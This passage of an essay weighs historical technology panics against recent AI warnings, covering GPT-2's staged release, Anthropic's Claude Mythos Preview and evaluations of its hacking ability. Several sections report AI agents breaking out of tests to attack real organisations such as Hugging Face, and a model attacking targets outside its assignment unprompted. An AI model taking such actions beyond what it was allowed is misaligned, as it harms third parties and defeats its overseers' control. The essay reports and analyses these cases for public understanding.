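- News outlets and authors, because frightening stories sell.
- Campaign groups, because donations and grants depend on the size of the problem. A US centre for missing children repeatedly claimed that online child pornography was a $20 billion business, and a newspaper columnist found that it had no evidence for the figure.
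- Companies selling protection. Makers of age-verification software lobbied for laws that would require it while experts still doubted that it worked.
- Business rivals. Google encouraged governments to investigate Microsoft, and Microsoft later did the same to Google.
- Politicians and academics, who gain attention and, in the academics' case, funding.

Thierer also points to a psychological effect that W. Phillips Davison described in 1983. People tend to think that the media influence others more than themselves, so they support restrictions they don't think they need themselves. All these groups repeat one another's claims, and each repetition makes the danger seem better established.

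Some people who warned about a technology also competed with the companies selling it. In the late 1880s Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, ran a publicity campaign about the dangers of his competitors' alternating current. Grady and Castro note that Elon Musk signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development and set up a rival AI company within a month.

But people also profit from reassurance. Thierer quotes the economist Julian Simon, who complained that special interests warn of shortages while nobody has the same stake in telling us that things are better than we think. That may be true of timber, but a manufacturer plainly has a stake in saying that its product is safe. U.S. Radium, for example, told New Jersey that its dial painters were healthy. Andreessen and Guo both invest in AI companies. A motive to exaggerate or play down a danger is a good reason to check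 someone's figures, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

Thierer defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a technology, especially one that the young use. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors apply the same definition to AI. The definition doesn't require the response to be excessive, so it also covers intense alarm about something truly dangerous. Thierer has a separate term for excess, "threat inflation", which means raising more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. But showing that a threat has been inflated requires doing that analysis first, and for AI the analysis is what people are arguing about.

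### Paul Ehrlich and the end of the world

Most panics about radio or novels concerned children's morals and health. Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old newspaper clippings about feared inventions, draws a comparison closer to the fear of human extinction. Its article *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) likens Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone, to the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass starvation in *The Population Bomb* (1968). The population has since grown from three and a half billion to more than eight billion without the famines Ehrlich foresaw, because farming became far more productive.

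The essay's strongest point is that false alarms can do harm. It blames Ehrlich's ideas for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, and warns that slowing AI down will also delay new medicines. The history is more complicated, because India had run a national family planning programme since 1952, 16 years before Ehrlich's book, and Song Jian, the missile scientist who did much to shape China's policy, drew on European computer models. Still, fear of overpopulation helped governments justify terrible things, and anyone proposing drastic measures against AI should take that seriously. Yudkowsky, for example, has proposed that governments be willing to bomb data centres that break an international agreement.

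The comparison with Ehrlich gives much weaker grounds for thinking that Yudkowsky is wrong. Ehrlich's predictions failed because he underestimated how much food farmers could grow. For Yudkowsky's to fail in a similar way, something would have to keep AI in check. Pessimists Archive gives two reasons to expect this, but neither depends on what happened to Ehrlich's predictions. The first is that returns to greater intelligence may diminish. The second is that chess, which Yudkowsky uses to illustrate how badly people would do against a superior machine, is a simple closed game that a computer can practise millions of times. A reader replied under the essay that this explains why computers mastered chess first, but not why they would never master anything messier.

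Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, asked how many years must pass without the world ending before a forecaster admits that the reasoning was wrong. Ehrlich's record is more useful for this question, and people could see that he was mistaken because he gave dates. Ben Landau-Taylor, who wrote the Palladium essay on predictions of apocalypse, observes that Yudkowsky avoids giving specific dates for superhuman AI. This may be honest uncertainty, but it makes Yudkowsky's forecast hard to test.

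Landau-Taylor describes how such forecasts usually develop. Someone works out that a trend would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, which is often correct. Others then vividly describe this happening within ten or 20 years, based on much weaker assumptions. Activists, journalists and novelists spread these descriptions without the caveats. After 20 or 30 years most people lose interest, usually without anyone refuting the original argument. He thinks people who fear AI are making the same leap from "possible" to "soon".

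Some of Landau-Taylor's examples do not belong on a list of false alarms. He points out that rich countries now have cleaner rivers and much less smog, and that industry has replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But he also says that most of these countries made companies clean up in the 1970s, when fear of pollution was intense. The forecasts of a poisoned planet were wrong partly because people acted on the fear, and in this case the rules written during the alarm worked rather well. Landau-Taylor wants readers to judge each forecast on its technical merits and to demand an argument with no missing steps, and he does not claim that the pattern of false alarms refutes anybody.

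### Old stories that nobody checked

Some popular examples of foolish alarm about technology are not true. Collections of bad predictions often quote the Irish science writer Dionysius Lardner as saying that passengers on fast trains would die of asphyxia. They cite no book or page, and the sentence does not seem to appear in anything he published. Lardner was enthusiastic about railways and wrote a long treatise on their economics. He once calculated that a runaway train would leave the Box Tunnel, on the line from London to Bristol, at 120 miles an hour, but he had overlooked friction and air resistance. Some of his contemporaries did worry about breathing engine smoke in tunnels, which was a sensible concern.

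Grady and Castro rightly call it a myth that a Paris audience fled in 1896 from a film of an approaching train. The film historian Martin Loiperdinger looked for reports from the time and found no evidence of a panic. The complaint that children "now love luxury" and have bad manners comes from Kenneth John Freeman's 1907 Cambridge dissertation, in which he summarised the grumbling of various ancient Greeks. Many articles wrongly attribute it to Socrates.

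Other stories are true but exaggerate how widespread the fear was. *The Teddy Bear Was Once Evil* says critics thought the toy would ruin girls' maternal instincts, and calls this "mainstream panic". The warning came from a Michigan priest in 1907, and newspapers around the country reprinted it, possibly because their readers found it funny. A clipping shows that someone expressed a fear, not that many people shared it, and a collection of alarming clippings leaves out the newspapers that were unconcerned about the same invention.

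Critics of technology also get this history wrong. Grady and Castro show that newspapers said bicycles caused insanity, but Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who campaigns against addictive software, claimed in the film *The Social Dilemma* that nobody was upset when bicycles appeared.

### What people were afraid of

Once the invented stories are gone, plenty of real ones remain, but they are about different things.

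| What people predicted | Examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moral decline | Cheap novels, jazz, film, radio drama | No clear sign of the predicted corruption |
| Lost jobs | Recorded music | Cinema musicians lost their work, but live music survived |
| Injury | Bicycles, trains, overhead electric wires | Bicycles and trains did not cause insanity, but the wires killed people |
| The end of civilisation | Bombing, overpopulation, pollution | Civilisation survived, in some cases after costly countermeasures |

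People have all four kinds of fear about AI, and if past fears of one kind proved wrong, that is only weak evidence about the others. Guo's remark about trains and electricity doesn't distinguish between them. Landau-Taylor dates the first popular fear of a technological apocalypse to just after the First World War, so only a few, recent cases resemble the fear of extinction by AI.

The critics were also partly right more often than the lists suggest. In 1889 New Yorkers watched a lineman, John Feeks, die in a tangle of overhead wires, and they reasonably demanded that the electric companies bury the cables. The composer John Philip Sousa made some silly predictions in his 1906 attack on "mechanical music", such as that people would stop learning to sing. But he also complained that record companies copied composers' work without paying, and Congress gave composers a right to payment in 1909.

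Grady and Castro call the musicians' fear of unemployment unfounded because recordings did not replace live shows. But after sound came to film in 1927, cinemas dismissed thousands of the musicians who had accompanied silent pictures. In 1942 the American musicians' union banned its members from making records. Polls showed that 73% of the public wanted legal action against the union, but it won royalties for its members. The overall effect on music was good, but that did little to help the cinema musicians who had lost their jobs.

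The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues that people judged the first cars as faster horses and missed what would happen when there were a great many of them. A single car compares well with a horse, since it doesn't tire and leaves no manure in the street. But millions of cars reshaped cities around roads and parking and filled the air with exhaust. Early critics who complained about noise and frightened horses were right to expect trouble, although they worried about the wrong problems.

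The same mistake is easy to make with AI. A single student who hands in an essay written by a chatbot has cheated, but once every student can do it, teachers can no longer use essays to judge what anyone has learned. Comparing the chatbot with a human writer would not reveal this effect.

### Wiener and Samuel

One early warning about intelligent machines hardly fits the panic cycle. In May 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), published an article in *Science* about machines that learn. He cited a checkers program that had learned to beat its author, the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel. Wiener argued that people who understand a machine in principle may still be too slow to follow what it is doing. If they cannot interrupt it in time, he warned, they had better be sure that the goal they gave it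 is the one they really want.

Samuel replied in the same journal that September. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or follow from rules the programmer set.

Neither man was selling newspapers or courting voters. Most of the public was unfamiliar with the machines they discussed, so Wiener was not repeating a popular fear. He also did not say when a disaster would happen. An opponent can fairly object that his warning went unfulfilled for decades, but it concerned machines that act faster than people can intervene, and it could hardly have come true while computers did so little on their own.

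Samuel was right that the checkers program had no desires, but this was a poor answer to Wiener's worry that people would specify the wrong goal. His claim that nothing comes out except what people put in is harder to defend now, because developers train systems on huge amounts of data and often cannot predict what the systems will do. OpenAI, for example, learned only afterwards that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. A defender of Samuel could still trace everything the agents did back to human choices about training, which would help decide who is to blame but would not have protected Hugging Face.

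### Fear as evidence

The usual reply to the panic argument, that it explains why people are afraid without showing that they are mistaken, is correct. If people are alarmed by safe and dangerous technologies alike, their alarm is no better a guide to the danger than a seller's routine assurance of safety. The sensible response is to set the alarm aside and look at the evidence. It would also be a mistake to treat alarm as a sign that a technology is safe.

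Some critics go further. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* (2019) uses the example of driverless cars, which collect data about their passengers and depend on networks that an enemy could attack. It questions whether the success of the first cars can tell us anything about these problems, and calls the record of past technologies "simply irrelevant" to new kinds of problem. This is nearly right about the machines, but the people reacting to them have not changed much, so the record is a good guide to how journalists, politicians and parents behave.

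Defenders of the panic argument can therefore make the more modest claim that, because people have so often raised false alarms, drastic action should require stronger evidence than a vivid scenario and a list of worried experts. That seems fair, although how much stronger depends partly on how often past alarms were false. Grady and Castro, however, want to postpone nearly all new law aimed at generative AI, not only drastic measures. Their history gives some support to postponing a ban, but very little to postponing a requirement to test products or report accidents, which would do far less harm if the alarm proved false.

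Thierer shows how to ask for better evidence, using the claim that violent video games make children violent. He asks whether research supports it, whether something else could explain the violence, whether all children react in the same way, and whether there is a milder remedy than a ban. The answers differ for different fears about AI. The suggestion that AI companions make lonely people lonelier is hard to prove, since lonely people may simply be more likely to use them. The cause is also uncertain in a 2023 report that a man had killed himself after talking to a chatbot. Grady and Castro dismiss the report as a repeat of what people once said about novels, but unlike a novel, a chatbot can reply to a suicidal person, so researchers would have to look at what it wrote.

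Investigators have documented a case of AI agents escaping a test and attacking another company, so the claim that this can happen has much stronger support than the fear of extinction, which is the hardest to check against documented cases. Researchers can test parts of the extinction argument, such as whether a system obeys its operators when it has a chance not to, but they cannot wait for an extinction to test all of it.

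## Developers' warnings about their own models

The makers of most technologies discussed so far offered reassurance, while outsiders raised the alarm. AI developers have sometimes raised the alarm themselves by announcing that they had built a model too risky to release. Such an announcement combines a capability claim (the model can do something new) with a hazard claim (people will come to harm if others get it). Outsiders can test the capability within weeks if the developer gives them access. The harm depends on who uses the model and how well potential victims defend themselves, so people may dispute it long after they agree on the capability.

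### GPT-2 and the staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening passage, the model could continue it for a page or more in convincing English, although it usually needed a few tries and sometimes made errors such as describing fires under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four possible misuses: writing misleading news, impersonating others online, filling social media with abusive or fake posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model and released a smaller one, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full model's size.

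The company called the decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and expected other researchers to be able to reproduce the model. It wanted to limit who had the model at first and give people time to discuss the implications. It did not mention human extinction or a model escaping control.

In the debate over releasing GPT-2, some people compared it with Photoshop, which had already made it possible to fake pictures. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. This was a sensible kind of reply because it named differences that could affect how much harm the fakes did, though it could not show how much harm GPT-2 would do.

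In May OpenAI switched to a "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time and watching what happened. The sizes below are in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| 2019 | Version released | OpenAI's position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Too much risk of misuse to publish the full model |
| May | 355 million | Riskier than the small version, but many others could already build something similar |
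| August | 774 million | More than five groups had reproduced GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

OpenAI also gave outside researchers early access. In August it reported a Cornell University study in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. In a later Cornell survey, readers gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72. OpenAI said in November that the small difference made it more willing to release the full model. Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

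OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, and warned that this was not good enough to use alone. Such a detector can produce mostly false alarms when machine-written text is rare. If 100 of 10,000 articles come from a machine and the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind, it will flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human-written ones, so more than four in five flags will be wrong.

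Poor detection also weakens OpenAI's report of no strong evidence of misuse, since some misuse could have gone unnoticed. The public also didn't have access to the full model during those nine months. Still, OpenAI and its partners looked for misuse and found people discussing spam and phishing but no actual cases. This is some evidence against the fear that GPT-2 would do serious harm. It is much weaker evidence about later models, because OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the output became more reliable.

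### The charge of crying wolf

A simpler version of the story lasted. In November 2019 The Verge ran the headline *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous to share*, and explained in the article that OpenAI had feared fake news, spam and disinformation. OpenAI did not use the words "too dangerous" in its February announcement. The phrase is a fair summary of withholding a model for fear of misuse, but it leaves out which danger OpenAI had in mind and how unsure it was.

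Critics now cite GPT-2 as an early case of AI researchers crying wolf. Kevin Roose, the *New York Times* columnist who moderated the DealBook Summit panel, said more broadly that people were starting to discount the warnings because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". GPT-2 is a poor example of this, since OpenAI had never said it might end the world.

Several other famous warnings also do not contain the failed prediction that critics remember. The 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause gave no date for a disaster. Neither did the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction that year, which did not propose a particular policy either. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technique behind current AI, said in 2023 that machines might become smarter than people within five to 20 years. He may be wrong, but the period he gave does not end until 2043.

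Some of the criticism is fair. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, proposed strict duties for developers of models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations. Companies had already released models trained with more calculations than that, without any catastrophe. The threshold was probably too low, and proposals like this make later ones easier to dismiss. But people can support a precaution without forecasting the harm. If a rule guards against a 5% risk, the harm usually would not have happened even without the rule.

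Undated warnings, like Yudkowsky's, are hard to test. A developer who wants people to believe its next warning would do better to say what the model can do, what harm the developer expects and by when.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic came closer to that standard on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that AI models can now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon to people less committed to using them safely, with possibly severe effects on economies, public safety and national security.

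In 2019 OpenAI worried about what people might do with GPT-2, whereas Anthropic described work its model had already done. Outsiders could check some of that work, because Anthropic named three sets of flaws that software maintainers had since repaired. For many of the others it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. The hash does not reveal the document, but it lets anyone confirm later that Anthropic has not changed it.

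Anthropic restricted the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in credits to look for and repair flaws. In NeuroLogica Blog's *AI May Disrupt The Internet* (2026), the neurologist and sceptic Steven Novella took the warning seriously and reported Anthropic's estimate that it was 12 to 18 months ahead of its competitors.

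About two months later Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company had gone from finding existing safeguards inadequate to selling a public version. The release resembles the GPT-2 case but is less of a reversal, because Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release such models widely once it had better safeguards. Fable 5 also passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, so the public did not get the ability that Anthropic had warned about.

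On 6 October Anthropic widened access for security professionals, with three tiers for different kinds of work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company still restricts that later model to vetted organisations. The same page reports that Opus 5.5, without its safeguards, scored 67.6% on a test of simulated cyberattacks. Mythos Preview had scored 29.2% on a test of the same name. If the tasks are comparable, Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public, is more capable without its safeguards than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic would not release in April, and its safeguards keep that ability from ordinary users.

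### The case that Anthropic exaggerated

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about large language models, replied within days with *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He argued that Anthropic had made one of its tests easier than real life by turning off a protective barrier called a sandbox, that freely available models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote, although he accepted that the demonstration showed a need to improve regulation and security. A reader commented that calling a model too dangerous seemed to be a common trick for getting headlines.

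The computer scientist Cal Newport made a similar point with benchmark scores in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*. Mythos had scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newport considered this solid progress rather than a nightmarish leap. The failure rate, however, fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. Neither comparison measures how much more dangerous the model was.

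Marcus wrote his other article, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, in May about a graph from METR, though it is often read as a reply to the cyber warning. The graph plots how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that a model completes half the time. For Mythos, the figure had reached at least 16 hours. Marcus objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the graph covers only software. He also argued that few things keep doubling forever, just as a baby that doubles its weight in four months will not weigh a trillion pounds by college.

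He also cited the technology writer Ramez Naam, who found Mythos close to the existing trend on a broad index of AI abilities. According to Zvi in *Claude Mythos #3*, Naam reasoned that Mythos was well above the trend for Anthropic's own models mainly because Anthropic had moved from behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead of it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed whether the comparison meant much.

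Marcus made one prediction that can be checked, though only indirectly. He expected Mythos to complete under 20% of the jobs on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how much online work a machine can do. Anthropic has since reported 17.9% for Fable 5.1, a later model, so he was probably right about Mythos Preview. But Anthropic also reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which came out only a few months after his article, so the reassurance was brief.

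### What the tests found

The UK government's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos Preview. According to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, its job was to find out whether the model was a real step forward, not to judge Anthropic's motives. It was well placed to do this because it had been testing AI models' hacking skills since 2023.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute's first report, found that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time in short expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that it thought would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed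 to complete a second simulation.

Marcus's point about reliability applies less to attacks like these. An employer has to check everything done by a worker who fails half the time, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five will work is 83%. In practice, a failed attempt might alert the victim. The simulations had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded only that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks after someone had given it a way in. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

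In May the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first in three of ten. With so few attempts, chance alone would give Mythos a lead at least that large nearly one time in five, even if the two models were equally good.

A wider comparison in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives more reason to think the gap was real. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. It estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). Some of the data came from the developers, so the comparison is not fully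 independent.

Epoch also found a reason for part of the disagreement. People who said GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos were often looking at results from an early version of Mythos, which GPT-5.5 nearly matched. Anthropic's partners had received a much stronger version. Scores on several older benchmarks, including the one Newport cited, were also close to the maximum, so those benchmarks could hardly show a large gap. Mythos could therefore be roughly on trend for general ability, as Marcus said, and well ahead of trend at exploiting flaws.

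The evidence that Mythos was much better at finding flaws is weaker. At 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given many companies credits to search for flaws, and an older model might have found many of them with the same funding. When Mythos examined curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, it reported five flaws, of which one was real but minor and four were false. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools.

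The security company AISLE went further and claimed that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw in a passage that somebody has already picked out is much easier than finding it in a whole program, and AISLE sells a competing approach. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's main advantage in this task was raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered, which saves people a lot of checking.

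### GPT-6 Astra and the break-ins of 2026

OpenAI rates its models on its own scale, the Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 it treated a model as "High" risk for cyberattacks for the first time, as a precaution. In August, according to Reuters, the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level. OpenAI confirmed that rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. The "Critical" rating therefore meant that OpenAI would release the model only with restrictions.

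OpenAI both wrote the scale and awarded the rating, so outside evidence matters. According to The Next Web (September 2026), the AI Security Institute tested a version of Astra before release with the safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a different risk from the one in most of the warnings about Mythos, which concerned what people might do with that model.

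By then, something of the kind had happened outside a simulation:

- In tests dating back to April, three Anthropic models broke into the systems of three real organisations, as Anadolu Agency reported in July.
- In July, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face.
- During the summer, other OpenAI agents probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press.
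- In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters.

These incidents partly fill a gap in the institute's evidence because the targets were real, though they do not show how well defended those targets were. They also only partly match the public warnings, because Anthropic had feared that careless or malicious people would gain access to its models' abilities, and in these cases the developers themselves were using the models. One of the three Anthropic models, Mythos 5, was being withheld from the public, but limiting who may use a model does not prevent accidents while its developer is testing it.

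### Why a company might warn

Radium companies had strong reasons to deny danger, and U.S. Radium did so, hiding its own investigators' findings. Anyone reading its statements could assume that they understated the danger. An AI company has mixed interests, so its warnings are harder to interpret.

A warning about a model can also advertise it, because saying that a model can break into any major operating system implies that it is a very good programmer. Project Glasswing gave some of the world's largest companies access to Mythos, and Anthropic planned to charge them once their free credits ran out. Fable 5 then went on sale at twice the price of the company's Opus models. However, Anthropic already had plenty of customers. *Against credulous AI hype*, a critique of the excitement about Mythos, quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin as saying that the company's annual revenue rate had already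 risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months.

A company that warns about its own models can also use the warning to encourage rules that suit it. Anthropic used the Glasswing announcement to argue that the US and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI and that governments should help maintain it. It also invited other developers to help it set industry standards. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters. Large developers can afford testing and paperwork that might ruin a small competitor. This is a reason to ask someone other than the large developers to write the rules, though it does not make the rules bad.

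Warnings can also reduce a developer's sales. According to a notice reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after releasing them, to comply with US export controls. It restored access on 1 July. It is unclear whether Anthropic's own warnings led to the controls, but a government has an obvious reason to restrict models that their developer calls dangerous. OpenAI also gave up sales when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests. Edison did not risk his own sales in this way when he attacked his competitors' electric current.

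A commercial motive weakens a warning as evidence but does not make it false. The jar maker that advertised a radium source free of arsenic wanted sales, but the Revigator did contain arsenic. Marcus may be right that Anthropic enjoyed the publicity, but only his technical objections bear on whether Mythos was dangerous.

Neither historical comparison could settle that question. People who remembered GPT-2 might have expected the Mythos warning to come to nothing, while those who remembered radium might have expected developers to hide the danger. The AI Security Institute's tests showed in a few weeks what the model could do, and they also showed the limits of the institute's evidence. The tests depended on Anthropic giving the institute access. A developer that behaved like U.S. Radium could refuse access unless the law entitled testers to it.

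### Which warnings have come true

The record so far is mixed, and the capability claims have done better than the hazard claims.

| Warning | Result so far | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 can write convincing fake articles | Borne out | Cornell's surveys of readers |
| People will use GPT-2 for fake news and spam | Not borne out by November 2019 | OpenAI found no cases, though detection was poor |
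| Mythos is much better at exploiting flaws | Borne out | AI Security Institute and Epoch AI |
| Mythos is much better at finding flaws | Uncertain | More flaws recorded, but also more spending |
| Other developers will soon have similar models | Largely borne out | GPT-5.5 matched the early Mythos by May |
| Astra poses a critical cyber risk | Partly supported | The institute's simulations, but the rating is OpenAI's |
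| AI hacking will do severe damage to society | Too early to judge | Real break-ins, but no known damage on that scale |

Competitors caught up so quickly that the estimate of a 12 to 18 month lead looks much too high, at least for hacking. The shorter lead made the danger more urgent because it left defenders less time.

The final warning in the table may be hard to judge even several years from now. Novella hoped that Mythos would turn out like the Y2K problem. Many older computers stored years as two digits and might have failed on 1 January 2000. Programmers worked on the problem for more than a decade, very little went wrong, and many people concluded that there had never been any danger. If Anthropic's partners repair enough flaws in time, people could dismiss a correct warning about AI hacking in the same way.

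Researchers could test the warning by comparing organisations that repaired their software early with those that did not. If attackers using AI did far more damage to the second group, the warning would have been justified. If both groups escaped, the warning would look exaggerated, but the evidence would not be conclusive, because many of the flaws were in shared software. Repairing that software protects even organisations that ignored the warning, provided they install the update.

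## What a count of past alarms can show

Some people dismiss warnings about AI by saying that warnings about new technology nearly always prove false. To test that claim, researchers would have to collect past warnings without regard to how they turned out, then check which were right. Most existing lists don't meet this standard because their compilers were looking for one kind of mistake.

### Counting false alarms and missed dangers

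The best-known count concerns health and environmental regulation. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined the complaint that governments often regulate risks that turn out to be trivial or imaginary. Critics blame the precautionary principle, which says that governments may act against a plausible serious harm before scientists have proved it. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They cite one compilation, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997), as a source for 28 of these cases.

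Hansen and Tickner accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the activity because of the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they defined as 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. Four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
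| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms were a 1976 American campaign to vaccinate everyone against swine flu, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin from 1977, restrictions on using radiation to kill germs in food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease came back. Only the saccharin and food irradiation cases involved fear of a product or technology, since the other two were responses to disease.

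PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, cited the result as evidence that precaution is "nearly always beneficial". The count does not support this. In 32 cases nobody knows yet whether the risk was real, and in 11 the authorities took no precaution that could have been beneficial.

The count also doesn't show that only 4 in 88 warnings are false. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, so that alarm was false in the ordinary sense. Hansen and Tickner leave it out because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. That makes sense in a study of over-regulation, but not in an estimate of how often people are alarmed for no reason. A commentary from Cambridge Network makes a similar complaint about the definition. Setting aside the unresolved and mixed cases leaves 28 real risks and four false alarms, so one in eight is false. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms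 as false would raise the share to 15 in 43, or about a third.

The verdicts are also open to dispute. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, responded to an earlier publication of the same count. He objected that Hansen and his colleagues had called some risks real when nobody had shown any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. Such criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as real. The 28 real risks include the flavouring monosodium glutamate, although food regulators generally consider it safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but doubt that this would produce many more false alarms.

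Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that had been called false alarms. The list leaves out warnings that clearly proved right, such as those about smoking and lung cancer, because nobody calls them false alarms any more. It should therefore contain a higher share of false alarms than a fair sample of warnings would, so it is striking that Hansen and Tickner could confirm so few.

Their chapter appeared in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a collection with the opposite bias. The first volume, published in 2001, covered 14 hazards, all of them missed dangers that somebody had warned about in time. The editors had invited industry representatives to suggest cases where precaution proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. For the 2013 volume, they chose topics on the advice of scientists, including members of an academy for occupational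 and environmental health. Most of the new cases, such as leaded gasoline and DDT, were again missed dangers.

According to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the editors of the first volume asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came and what the authorities then did or failed to do. These are good questions for finding out why officials ignore warnings, and the agency found that they had ignored even "loud and late" ones. But the book excluded warnings that officials ignored with no bad result, so its cases give a misleading idea of how often warnings prove right.

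Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, came closer to a fair count. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review published by the institute whose press published his book, he took 31 public controversies between 1948 and 1971 from an earlier study by Edward Lawless. He judged each warning using about 30 more years of research, and found that 18 were valid and 13, or 42%, were not valid. Lawless meant his cases to be representative, but he picked them from more than 200 without strict criteria. Even if they were a random sample, with only 31 cases the true share of false warnings could plausibly be anything from a quarter to three-fifths.

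Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning was valid. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to prove true if they appeared when the news was not already full of other health threats. Heavily publicised warnings were no more or less likely to prove true than others.

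These are useful rules of thumb, but they would have counted against Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* (1962) warned about DDT and other pesticides. She wrote as a journalist and a citizen, and readers were already nervous after other scares. Yet pesticides were seriously harming wildlife. The rules also give mixed results for AI. The AI Security Institute's test reports are close to the kind of source that Mazur found most reliable, but they appear amid many other warnings.

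Sources can disagree about how to classify even a well-documented episode. Resources calls the 1959 alarm over weedkiller on cranberries false, while Hansen and Tickner list it as unresolved.

### A proposed dataset of technology alarms

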